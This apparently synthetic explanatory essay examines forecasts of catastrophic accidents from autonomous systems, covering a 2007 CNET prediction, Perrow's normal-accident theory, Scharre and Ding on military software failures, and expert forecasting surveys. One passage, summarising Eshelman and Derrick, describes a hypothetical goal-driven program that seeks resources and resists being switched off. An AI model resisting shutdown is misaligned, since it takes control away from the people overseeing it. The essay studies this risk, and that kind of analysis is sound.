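# Forecasts of catastrophic accidents from autonomous systems and their effect on AI policy

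## The 2007 prediction and the terms needed to judge it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless trains, automatic trading programs, some weapons and AI agents that work through long computer tasks by themselves. Since at least 2007, people who study such systems have predicted that one would soon cause a catastrophe by accident, and they have usually added that the shock would transform regulation. These are separate predictions, because a disaster might leave the law largely unchanged, and governments might act out of fear before any disaster happened. The distinction matters for AI policy because people who expect a catastrophe to bring about regulation have less reason to press for a law now.

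The technology news site CNET published a short version of the forecast in September 2007. The prediction was that a catastrophic disaster caused by an autonomous computer system's decision was a few years away, and that the political response would be on the scale of the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. It included no year or death toll.

### Who made the prediction

The surviving summary of the article does not name the speaker. He was most likely Wendell Wallach, a lecturer at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics who had earlier founded and run two computer consulting companies. In a December 2006 lecture, nine months before the CNET article, Wallach (2007) told a Florida colloquium that people might be "just on the cusp of the first crisis" caused by a machine doing something nobody had anticipated. He was also due to speak in September 2007 at the Singularity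 Summit, a San Francisco conference about machines that might one day outthink people, according to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' announcement, *Wendell Wallach on the Singularity*. The summit took place on 8 and 9 September and drew more than 40 media outlets, according to *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro, 2007). BioEdge's *Is Your Toaster a Moral Agent?* quoted Wallach asking there whether lacking a nervous system that emotions can hijack might give a machine a moral advantage.

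All of this evidence is circumstantial. Ronald Bailey covered the Summit at length for Reason magazine, but his article *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) mentions neither Wallach nor the prediction. It is therefore safer to attribute the prediction to CNET, with Wallach as the probable source.

Bailey's report shows that the prediction was modest by the standards of that conference. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that self-improving AI would seek resources and could compete dangerously with people. Peter Voss, who had founded an AI company, expected AI "almost certainly in less than 10 years". The CNET prediction required only ordinary software, not a superhuman machine, with control over something dangerous in a situation its designers had not foreseen. Wallach had told his Florida audience that engineers already could not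 always predict what their systems would do.

### What Wallach and Allen wrote

In October 2008, Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen published a similar forecast on their blog, Moral Machines. *6 Ways to Build Robots that Will Not Harm Humans* begins by calling it "just a matter of time" until a decision by a computer or robot causes a human disaster, very likely in circumstances its designers could not predict. The post omits the CNET article's timeframe of a "few years", so the forecast could come true at any time but can never be proved wrong.

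The post then discusses six strategies for preventing harm, and Wallach and Allen rate how likely most of them are to succeed. The first is to keep machines in "stupid situations", where they never have to make decisions with unpredictable consequences. They rate its chances as extremely low because engineers were already building systems whose actions they could not always predict, customers wanted machines that do many different things, and the strategy would require an immediate halt to development. The second is to keep dangerous weapons out of the hands of machines, which they rate "too late" because cruise missiles and Predator drones already existed. They thought it might still be possible to restrict which weapons such systems carry and where armies use them.

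Two strategies are rated moderate. The first is to program robots with rules, such as the Ten Commandments or the laws in Isaac Asimov's robot fiction. Rules can work in very limited settings, but two people may give a robot conflicting orders, and a robot that must protect people has to know that a surgeon holding a knife over a patient is not an attacker. The second is to program in a single principle, such as the greatest good for the greatest number. This takes enormous knowledge and computing power, and it can give answers that most people reject, such as that a doctor should kill a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs.

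The fifth strategy is to educate a robot as one educates a child, which the authors call promising if a few technological breakthroughs arrive. The sixth is to build in empathy, emotions and the ability to read non-verbal cues. The authors don't rate it separately, but they expected it to improve the previous three strategies.

Only the first two strategies would have kept machines away from danger, and Wallach and Allen rated those two worst. The other four involve giving machines some moral judgement, the subject of Wallach and Allen's book, *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, which went on sale the day of the post. They had a new research field to promote, and predicting a disaster helps justify funding it, so it seems fair to give their ratings somewhat less weight. Their reason for the first rating does not depend on the book, though. If buyers want flexible machines,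 and those machines meet situations that nobody tested, some will behave unexpectedly whether or not anyone works out how to teach a robot ethics.

In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, a 2009 article for the magazine Philosophy Now, Wallach named computer systems that control power grids, financial networks or lethal weapons as the most likely to hurt a number of people. He thought a robot nurse was much less likely to affect many lives. He and Allen cited a past case for each of the three kinds of system. Wallach's 2006 lecture cited the Asian financial crisis of 1997, which he said automated trading had made worse. The book uses the American blackout of 2003, and a reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes its description of control systems at power plants that started shutdown procedures and left "almost no time for human intervention". The 2008 post mentions a semi-autonomous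 South African army cannon that "went haywire" in October 2007, killing nine soldiers and wounding fourteen.

The two men wrote less about politics, and what they wrote does not match the CNET prediction well. The post does not discuss how governments would react to a disaster. Its only related comment is that commercial and military imperatives "make this train hard to derail", which suggests that a dramatic response is unlikely. The book's last chapter does contain a political forecast, which Wallach read aloud in December 2008 and which appears in Wallach (2010). It predicts that legislatures will probably face demands to restrict research on sophisticated AI, or to ban its development outright, long before they consider rights for robots. But it attributes those demands to public confusion, anxiety and fear about what technology may do to human identity and community, and does not mention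 an accident. Wallach had raised the same policy choice at the end of his 2006 lecture, printed as *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (2007), where he asked whether society should embrace, relinquish or regulate machines that make decisions. He did not tie that question to a disaster either. If he was CNET's speaker, he linked disaster to political response more closely in that prediction than in any of these texts.

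### Four claims in one sentence

Forecasters who want an honest score write in advance the resolution criteria, which are the rules for judging whether a forecast came true. The 2007 sentence had none, so anyone judging it has to supply them. It contains four claims, about date, size, cause and political response, and each needs its own rule.

**Date.** Most readers in 2007 would have taken "a few years" to mean by 2010 or perhaps 2012, and hardly anyone would have stretched it to 2020. The deadline strongly affects how likely the prediction is to come true. If such a disaster has a constant 5 per cent chance of happening in any year, given that it has not happened before, the chance of at least one within *n* years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 14 per cent over three years and 64 per cent over twenty. Someone who says "soon" is therefore much more likely to be wrong than someone who says "eventually",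 even if they agree on the yearly rate.

**Size.** A catastrophe threshold is the number of deaths or amount of damage above which a forecast or law counts an event as catastrophic. The comparison with 11 September, when nearly 3,000 people died, describes the political response and does not set a threshold for the disaster itself. In their 2008 post, Wallach and Allen still placed the disaster in the future, although they knew that the South African cannon had killed nine people. This suggests that they either considered nine deaths too few or did not regard the malfunction as a decision by the machine.

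A threshold also has to specify whether it applies to a single event or a running total. The chapter that Wallach read aloud borrows an example from Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. In it, half the cars on American roads drive themselves, and deaths fall from about 42,000 a year to about 31,000, but the manufacturers may still face ten thousand lawsuits over deaths that people blame on the software. Together, those deaths would exceed almost any threshold, but they would not qualify as a catastrophe under a single-event rule because they would occur a few at a time.

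The main difficulty is in judging the cause, because the definition of an autonomous system given at the start sets no minimum level of intelligence. It therefore includes thermostats and the shutdown controls of power plants. The Notre Dame reviewer criticized the same breadth in the book, which uses "(ro)bots" for both physical robots and software. The category groups power grids, which can fail faster than people can react, with data-mining programs that a company could easily have someone supervise. The reviewer also thought that the emphasis on autonomy drew attention away from simpler protections. A lift, for example, is in effect a robot train, but it raises no dilemma about whom to run over because its shaft keeps people off the track.

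The CNET prediction also requires that an autonomous system's decision cause the disaster, but in most real cases software is one contributor among several. Wallach claimed only that automated trading exacerbated the 1997 crisis. Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* recounts that official investigators reached a similar conclusion about trading algorithms in the 2010 stock market crash. If exacerbating a crisis were enough, the first disaster would have come a decade before the CNET prediction. Complex technology can also fail badly without any machine decision. In May 2010, Wallach and Allen (2010) discussed the BP oil spill on their blog as a cautionary tale, but nobody would count it as a success for the 2007 forecast. Investigators may be unable to determine whether a system's decision caused a disaster. *AI Accidents*, from the Center for Security and Emerging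 Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, warns that it is often difficult or impossible to understand why AI systems act as they do.

An accident is also harm that neither the operator nor the developer intended, while misuse is harm that a person intended and used the system to cause. At the Summit, James Hughes, who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, cited the Storm worm, a malicious program that had infected over 50 million computers and launched attacks whenever it detected an attempt to stop it. The worm was an autonomous system because nobody approved the individual attacks. But the people who released it meant it to do harm, so it was misuse and should not count as evidence that an accident forecast was correct.

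**Political response.** Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. The attacks of September 11, 2001 are among the strongest examples. Within a month the United States was at war in Afghanistan, within seven weeks Congress had passed the Patriot Act, and within fifteen months it had created the Department of Homeland Security. A response "on the scale of 9/11" therefore means more than hearings and a new reporting rule. Writers on AI risk use a narrower term, warning shot, for an AI accident that is smaller than the worst they fear and could persuade people to act before a larger one. An event can be a focusing event without being a warning shot if people think the problem it reveals is already as bad as it will get.

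The response claim depends on the other three, which gives the whole forecast a simple structure:

P(disaster and response) = P(disaster) × P(response, given a disaster)

Someone who gives the disaster a 40 per cent chance of happening before the deadline, and a strong response a 50 per cent chance if it does, should give the full prediction a 20 per cent chance. If the deadline passes without a disaster, the prediction has failed, but the part about the response is untested and the forecaster may have been right about it. The prediction also fails if governments pass strict laws without a disaster, although the laws could make it seem correct.

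### An invented crash

Suppose in March 2014 a haulage company is running a convoy of driverless lorries on a motorway, with one supervisor watching twenty of them from a distant office. Roadworkers have left a reflective sign in the wrong lane. In fog, the first lorry's software misclassifies the sign as a wall and brakes hard. The lorries behind, running the same software, swerve together into two coaches and a fuel tanker. Sixty-four people die, and the damage comes to $700 million. The supervisor's screen had shown an alert six seconds before the first impact. Fourteen months later, the national parliament passes a law requiring a licence for every driverless lorry.

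Whether this fulfils the 2007 prediction depends on rules that the prediction never supplied.

| Question | The crash counts if the rule is | The crash does not count if the rule is |
|---|---|---|
| Date | within ten years of September 2007 | within three years |
| Autonomy | nobody approved the lorry's individual actions | nobody was in a position to step in |
| Cause | the software's decision contributed | the decision would have caused the disaster without anyone else's mistake |
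| Size | at least 50 deaths | at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Response | a new national law on autonomous vehicles | new laws and agencies comparable to those after 9/11 |

A careful person could defend any of the ten rules. Five choices between two rules give 32 possible sets of resolution criteria. The prediction is fulfilled only if every part holds, so the crash fulfils it under exactly one of the 32 sets.

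The classification also depends on motive. If a blackmailer, rather than a careless road crew, had moved the sign to wreck the convoy, the crash would be misuse, even though the lorry would make the same decision and the same people would die. The operator and the developer would be as innocent as before, so the test for misuse has to come first. Otherwise, every act of sabotage by an outsider would count as an accident. If a bored teenager had moved the sign with no thought of hurting anyone, the crash would be an accident.

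Someone who chooses the criteria after a crash can choose them to reach a particular verdict, so the fairest substitute for criteria written in 2007 is the reading an ordinary CNET reader would have accepted then. That reader would probably have expected a single event by about 2012 that killed at least hundreds of people, caused mainly by a machine's decision and without anyone intending the harm. They would probably also have expected a government to respond with new powers and new institutions within a year or two. The numbers are a judgement, and a stricter or looser judge could change them somewhat. The invented crash would miss on date, size and political response, and arguably on cause.

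## Accident theory and why a disaster was expected

Wallach and Allen called a disaster "just a matter of time" without naming the machine or the year. They could do this because they were reasoning from how complicated systems behave rather than from a count of past accidents. That kind of reasoning was already about half a century old. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave an early version in a December 1959 lecture.

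### Machines that outpace correction

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that a machine can only do what its makers put into it, so that somebody can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a kind of draughts program that improved by reviewing records of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

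Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they built. But if they understand it only after it has finished its task, they can't prevent any harm it has done. An off switch doesn't solve the problem either, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense the position of his body.

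Wiener's other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Even a slow machine can do a lot of damage if the harm builds up faster than the operator finds out about it. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He worried most about machines that learn to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game were wrong, such a machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

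Eshelman and Derrick (2015) later built their whole case on the wrong-purpose half of this argument. Their article in an American military journal, *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, borrowed Omohundro's claim that a goal-driven program will seek resources and resist being switched off. Such a program might shut down a power grid that people need but it doesn't, even if no part has broken. Eshelman and Derrick conceded that nobody had yet built a machine of the kind they feared. The most influential theory of technological disaster, by contrast, started from an accident that had already happened.

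### Normal accidents

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident and concluded that such events are "normal" in some systems, meaning that they follow from the way the system is built, however rare they are. His full theory, published in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, rests on two properties of these systems.

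Perrow argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one rapidly changes the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers know what to watch. Timetabling mistakes at a university can usually wait to be fixed, because a university is complex but loosely coupled.

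In his view, better management does not remove the problem, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of management. According to the summary in Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), tight coupling requires central authority because small mishaps escalate quickly, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand how the system works.

Three Mile Island shows how the two properties combine. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells Perrow's account. A seal in the cooling system leaked, and moisture reached an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water got through. A repair tag for other equipment covered the light that would have shown the valve was closed. The reactor then shut itself down as designed, but the core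 was still hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam and stuck open, and its indicator light failed too.

All of this took 13 seconds. The operators faced some 2,000 alarms, and they took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, and the cleanup cost $1 billion.

Perrow's most pessimistic claim is that safety devices, such as the relief valve, can help cause accidents. Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding backups and alarms, but each addition is another part that can fail or interact with the rest, and people who trust a backup may take more risks. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, the test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow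 concluded that people should abandon some technologies if an accident could be bad enough.

Three engineers, Dulac, Marais and Leveson, argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that that conclusion goes too far. They accept what Perrow wrote about backups but object that he considered no other remedy. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, or separate parts so that failures cannot spread, and these measures often make a system simpler. They can also prepare for accidents without predicting every cause, as when they provide lifeboats on a ship. The objection seems right, and it suggests that accidents are inevitable mainly in systems whose owners refuse to simplify them. Owners often do refuse, because tightly coupled designs tend to be more efficient.

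### One fault in a Patriot battery

Perrow's theory also fits some automated weapons. Patriot is an American air defence system that detects and shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003 it shot down two friendly aircraft, and after the first of these, crews kept their batteries on standby so that they could not fire automatically. Scharre reconstructs the second, on 2 April, roughly as follows:

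1. Electromagnetic interference, possibly from radars set up close together, created a false radar track.
2. The battery's computer classified the track as an incoming ballistic missile, and the crew had no sign that it was false.
3. The operator switched the battery from standby to "ready" in order to prepare for an engagement.
4. The battery was in automatic firing mode, so "ready" amounted to an order to fire. The operator either did not know this or had forgotten it.
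5. The battery launched at a missile that did not exist. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 that was flying nearby and killed the pilot.

Army investigators never established why the interceptor found the jet. Neither the interference nor the firing mode would have done harm on its own. The standby rule was a new safeguard, and leaving standby released the weapon. The shootdown killed one person and, by the definitions given earlier, was also an accident caused by an autonomous system.

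The Patriot's record also shows how rare failures become likely when there are many chances for them to occur. By Scharre's count, the two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the system's 11 engagements in the war, but they were rare relative to the opportunities for error. Sixty batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon task force estimated that there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. If the chance of a fatal mistake was one in a million each time and there were two million occasions, the expected number of shootdowns would be two, and the chance of at least one would be 86 per cent. No realistic test programme would reliably find a fault that rare.

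### Organizations that seem to escape

Other researchers studied organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents: two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. They called these high-reliability organizations. Dulac and colleagues list the four features that were supposed to explain their safety records: everyone in the organization agrees that safety matters as much as performance, front-line staff can make decisions within a strong common culture, the organization learns from accidents and near misses, and it has plenty of backups. If this is right, a shared culture can solve Perrow's management dilemma by supplying the central control while individuals act on their own judgement.

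Dulac and colleagues doubt that the examples test Perrow's theory. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it less tightly coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers visited in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather. NASA, by contrast, was flying the Space Shuttle with more than 3,000 waivers for problems it had not fully resolved, and a good culture could not supply the missing engineering knowledge.

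The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, using the history of American nuclear weapons. This looked like a difficult case for Perrow, since there had been no accidental nuclear war or explosion. But Sagan found a long series of near misses and judged that they fitted Perrow's theory better. For example, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In 1968 a bomber on this patrol crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, it could have caused the kind of false alarm the patrol was meant to prevent.

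Ding describes a false alert in 1979 in which someone fed training data into the missile-warning computers just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against a Soviet attack that was not happening.

A defender of the high-reliability view can point out that none of these events became a catastrophe, which is the purpose of having several layers of protection. The record can't show whether the layers were good or the country was lucky, but it is evidence that the absence of a catastrophe doesn't mean that none nearly happened.

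*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an attempt to reconcile the two schools by considering how organizations change over time. A well-run organization starts out safe, but its staff gradually depart from written procedures because shortcuts save effort and nothing bad follows. Then an emergency forces all the parts to work closely together again, and people find they no longer understand the system. On this account, a long safe period can make an accident more likely because people become complacent.

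### Weapons that fail together

Perrow's theory concerns whether an accident will happen. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more interested in how much damage a machine can do before someone stops it, which he calls its damage potential. This depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the machine works, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a person takes to correct it.

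He compares four weapons that attack radars, assuming that all of them have the same faulty sensor, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Damage before a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | to attack one known or likely radar | one wrong target, within about four and a half minutes of flight |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | to search a wide area | one wrong target for each Harpy in the air, over more than two and a half hours |
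| Hypothetical drone that asks permission | to approve each target | one stray missile at a time |
| Hypothetical drone that does not ask | to send it on patrol | wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition |

The sensor is equally bad in every row, so the probability of an error in recognizing a target need not change, but the consequences differ enormously.

The danger grows when an army owns many copies of the same machine. Different people in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same one at once. Identical machines share the same flaws, so they can all fail together. If *n* machines fail independently, each with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is *pⁿ*, which is negligible when *n* is large. If they share a flaw and all meet the condition that triggers it, the chance is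 *p*.

An army might have 1,000 weapons, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, one weapon will fail about every ten days, and the army will learn to deal with it. If a single trigger makes all the weapons fail together, that will happen about once every 27 years on average. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the simultaneous failure is likely to be large enough to count as a catastrophe, and the weapons would look safe until it happened.

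Scharre reports a case in which the same software failure disabled several aircraft at once. Eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line, a condition nobody had tested the software against. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, also both involved the same automatic function.

The assumption that every copy meets the trigger is a strong one, since weapons in different places encounter different conditions. A single repair also fixes a shared flaw in every copy, which helps if a few early failures give warning, but not if all the copies fail at once.

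Scharre's remedy is to keep a person able to halt the machine. His best example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's report of five American missiles to be an error, because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. But a person also approved the first of the Patriot system's friendly-fire shootdowns in spring 2003, which killed the crew of a British Tornado. The computer had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile, the system for recognizing friendly aircraft had failed, and the operator trusted the machine. Scharre accepts this, and claims only that a person limits the number of failures. The Patriot crews did stop after each shootdown, which partly supports his claim.

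He also admits that nobody can calculate the overall risk. He cites an estimate that careful testing can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at that rate it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, and knowing how many there are does little to identify which ones could kill someone.

### Ding's rival account

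Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks all of these writers start their analysis too late. They concentrate on what happens once a military is using its software, although by one estimate 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions in military aviation come at the concept stage. In the usual "waterfall" method, the military writes its requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and the people who will operate it try it only near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much.

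Ding argues that this causes accidents in three ways. The software ends up with confusing screens and controls, the developers never learn how people will really use it, and known faults stay in place. In 1991, for instance, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, because the battery's clock lost precision when its computer ran for a long time. The failure did not come from the unforeseeable interactions that Perrow describes, since specialists knew about the fault and had written a repair. They gave it low priority because they assumed that nobody would leave the computer running for so long.

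Ding then examines four cases in detail, three accidents and a success.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display did not show the rate of change in altitude, so the crew had to compare readings and calculate it themselves. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, had pleaded for such an indicator in the 1970s. The crew's error also has a Perrow-style explanation, which is that the system may have automatically given the airliner's tracking number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so the crew were reading the wrong plane's altitude. Ding answers that an alert about the changed number would have prevented that confusion.

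Ding partly agrees with Perrow about the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. The false missile track that preceded the F/A-18's destruction was hard to foresee. The Tornado's destruction was easier to foresee, because training exercises had already shown that the Patriot had trouble recognizing friendly aircraft. Pilots were afraid to fly near the batteries. Ding also includes a third incident, in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to him.

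In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had become confused about which station controlled the steering and propellers. The touch-screen controls contradicted the Navy's own design principles. The captain habitually ran the system in a backup mode, partly because he did not understand its automatic functions, and that mode removed some built-in protections. Working around the rules made matters worse in this case, although high-reliability researchers usually praise experienced operators who do it.

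During the 2021 Kabul airlift, the US Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software that its own programmers had developed in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the number of flights overwhelmed the software, the programmers repaired it within 12 hours. Under Perrow's theory, one would expect trouble from such a hurried and complicated operation, but the software kept working after the repair.

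These cases show that some accidents that look "normal" were foreseeable, and that people had sometimes foreseen them. They do not show how much the waterfall method raises the risk. Ding describes it as the typical way to build military software, so it must also have produced many systems that have never had a serious accident. All four cases are American, and the success covers one 17-day mission, in which a software failure might have left a plane without a refuelling tanker but would probably not have caused a shootdown. Ding also doubts that rapid updating suits nuclear command systems.

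The two accounts are largely compatible, since poor procurement can be why a military ends up with a complex and tightly coupled system. They differ in what they imply about future accidents. If Perrow is right, more will happen whatever the developers do, while Ding's account implies that better procurement would prevent a good share of them.

People, not software, fired the missiles from the Vincennes and steered the McCain. This matters for any forecast about autonomous machines because much of the evidence behind the theory comes from machines that misled their operators rather than machines that acted alone.

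### From weapons to AI agents

Williams and Yampolskiy apply the same ideas to AI. Software that learns from examples is harder to understand than software that follows written rules, so putting it into a larger system adds interactive complexity. They also describe an older problem with controllers that adjust themselves to the equipment they run. Such a controller can work well for a long time while its settings drift, because steady conditions give it too little information to keep them accurate. Its good behaviour during that time is therefore no evidence that it is safe. Eventually the controller suddenly starts to swing back and forth, which gives it new information, and it settles down again.

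An AI agent has both of Perrow's properties, at least in theory. It acts through other programs whose responses its developers did not write, and its steps follow one another without a pause in which a person might notice a mistake. Making it wait for approval before any step it cannot undo would loosen the coupling but slow the agent down. It is less clear that adding a second program to explain or monitor the agent would help. Williams and Yampolskiy support such tools but warn that a wrong explanation can be worse than none. They cite Three Mile Island, where two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and added to the confusion.

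Scharre's point about identical copies also applies to agents, since one company may run thousands of them on the same model. Ding's account is more encouraging, because a developer that updates its software every few weeks hears from users much sooner than a defence contractor does. However, frequent updates also give operators less time to learn how the system behaves.

### What theory can forecast

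Perrow's claim that an accident is inevitable over a long enough period is compatible with almost any yearly rate. Using the formula given earlier for a constant rate:

| Yearly rate | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |

Failure eventually becomes certain in all three rows, so Perrow could be right about any of them, though at the lowest rate people would probably scrap the machine long before it failed. The 2007 prediction of a disaster within a few years requires a rate close to the one in the top row, and the theory doesn't provide that rate. Scharre goes further and argues that the rate often cannot be known in advance, because the failures that matter are the ones nobody has thought of.

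The size of an accident is also hard to predict. A system's capacity for damage, such as the number of missiles a drone carries, sets an upper limit, but most failures do far less damage than that. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, which was Perrow's model case, killed no one.

The theory is better at identifying which systems deserve worry, and it gives anyone choosing between two designs a reason to prefer the simpler, more loosely coupled one. But classifying a system takes judgement. The high-reliability researchers treated air traffic control as complex and tightly coupled, while Dulac and colleagues treat it as neither. If people classify a system as loosely coupled only after seeing its good safety record, no record can count as evidence against Perrow's theory.

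Perrow's reputation owes much to what happened after 1984. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of the updated edition, said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill had borne out his warnings perfectly. But he had not said which plant or ship would fail, or when, and some large accident was very likely in any fifteen years. The updated edition added a postscript on the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Perrow considered it the "quintessential" normal accident of the time, according to his publisher. The timing was known to the second and the systems were complex and closely linked, but January 2000 brought only minor faults. Years of repairs may have prevented something much worse, or the danger may have been small all along, and his theory is consistent with both.

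## Surveys and forecasting platforms that put numbers on the risk

Most estimates of the yearly risk of a catastrophic accident from autonomous systems come from asking people, because accident theory does not provide a rate and such accidents are too rare to calculate one from past cases. Respondents have included internet engineers, AI researchers, experienced forecasters and anyone with an account on a forecasting website. Their answers differ enormously, partly because each organizer had a different disaster in mind.

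### A scenario for 2020

In 2006, the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University asked a select group of internet specialists to react to several scenarios for 2020. In one, automated agents would push people out of activities such as surveillance and security so completely that the technology would create dangers nobody recognized until it was too late to reverse them. According to Elon University's *The 2006 Survey*, 42 per cent of the 742 respondents agreed with the scenario, 54 per cent disagreed and 4 per cent did not answer.

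The 42 per cent is the share of respondents who agreed that the scenario would happen, not the probability the group gave it. Someone who thinks an event has a 40 per cent chance should disagree that it will happen, and someone who thinks it has a 60 per cent chance should agree. The count therefore shows how many people put the chance above 50 per cent, but not how far from 50 per cent they were. Arent Greve, a professor at the Norwegian School of Economics, was unusual in giving a number, about 30 per cent.

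The scenario also combined several claims, so people could disagree with it for different reasons. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* reports that many engineers and computer scientists objected to the phrase "impossible to reverse". Glenn Ricart, a trustee of the Internet Society, expected unintended consequences that might "endanger or take human life" but thought people could undo them. Someone with his view could reasonably have chosen either answer. One anonymous respondent agreed with the scenario only if it meant that autonomous technology would cause one or more significant accidents.

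Pew said it wrote the scenario to start a discussion, not to describe the future it thought most likely, so the written comments are more useful than the totals. Seth Finkelstein, a programmer, dismissed the idea as an "AI bogeyman" that is always about 20 years away. An anonymous respondent expected data and security disasters by 2020, including the collapse of a major banking system, followed by a public outcry and new legislation. This closely resembles the forecast CNET published the next year, except that the respondent thought political pressures would probably cripple the new laws.

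### Panels of experts and forecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters estimated the chances of various global disasters, discussed their estimates in teams and revised them. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic events.

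The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. That is about 800 million people, whereas some online forecasting questions require only 100 deaths. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2.13 per cent chance by 2100. The median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. These forecasts have little bearing on the 2007 prediction, because someone could be almost certain that an autonomous system will kill several hundred people and still think 800 million deaths very unlikely.

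The institute now runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which also includes questions about smaller disasters. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), carried out late that summer, surveyed 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median answers of 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. Assuming the event does happen, the experts and superforecasters both gave it a 25 per cent chance of happening by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2035. For the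 experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 16 per cent by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31 per cent by 2035. These figures are approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

The causes panellists named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Two of these, infrastructure and weapons, were also on Wallach's 2009 list of dangerous systems. The question covers misuse as well as accidents, so the chance of an accident alone must be lower than 62 per cent.

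LEAP also repeated the tournament's question about the death of a tenth of humanity, for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gave it a 0.08 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2 per cent chance by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people by 2030, those figures rise to 1 per cent and 10 per cent. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before deaths reached that level. If governments don't act in time, these panellists' forecasts of a very large catastrophe are too low.

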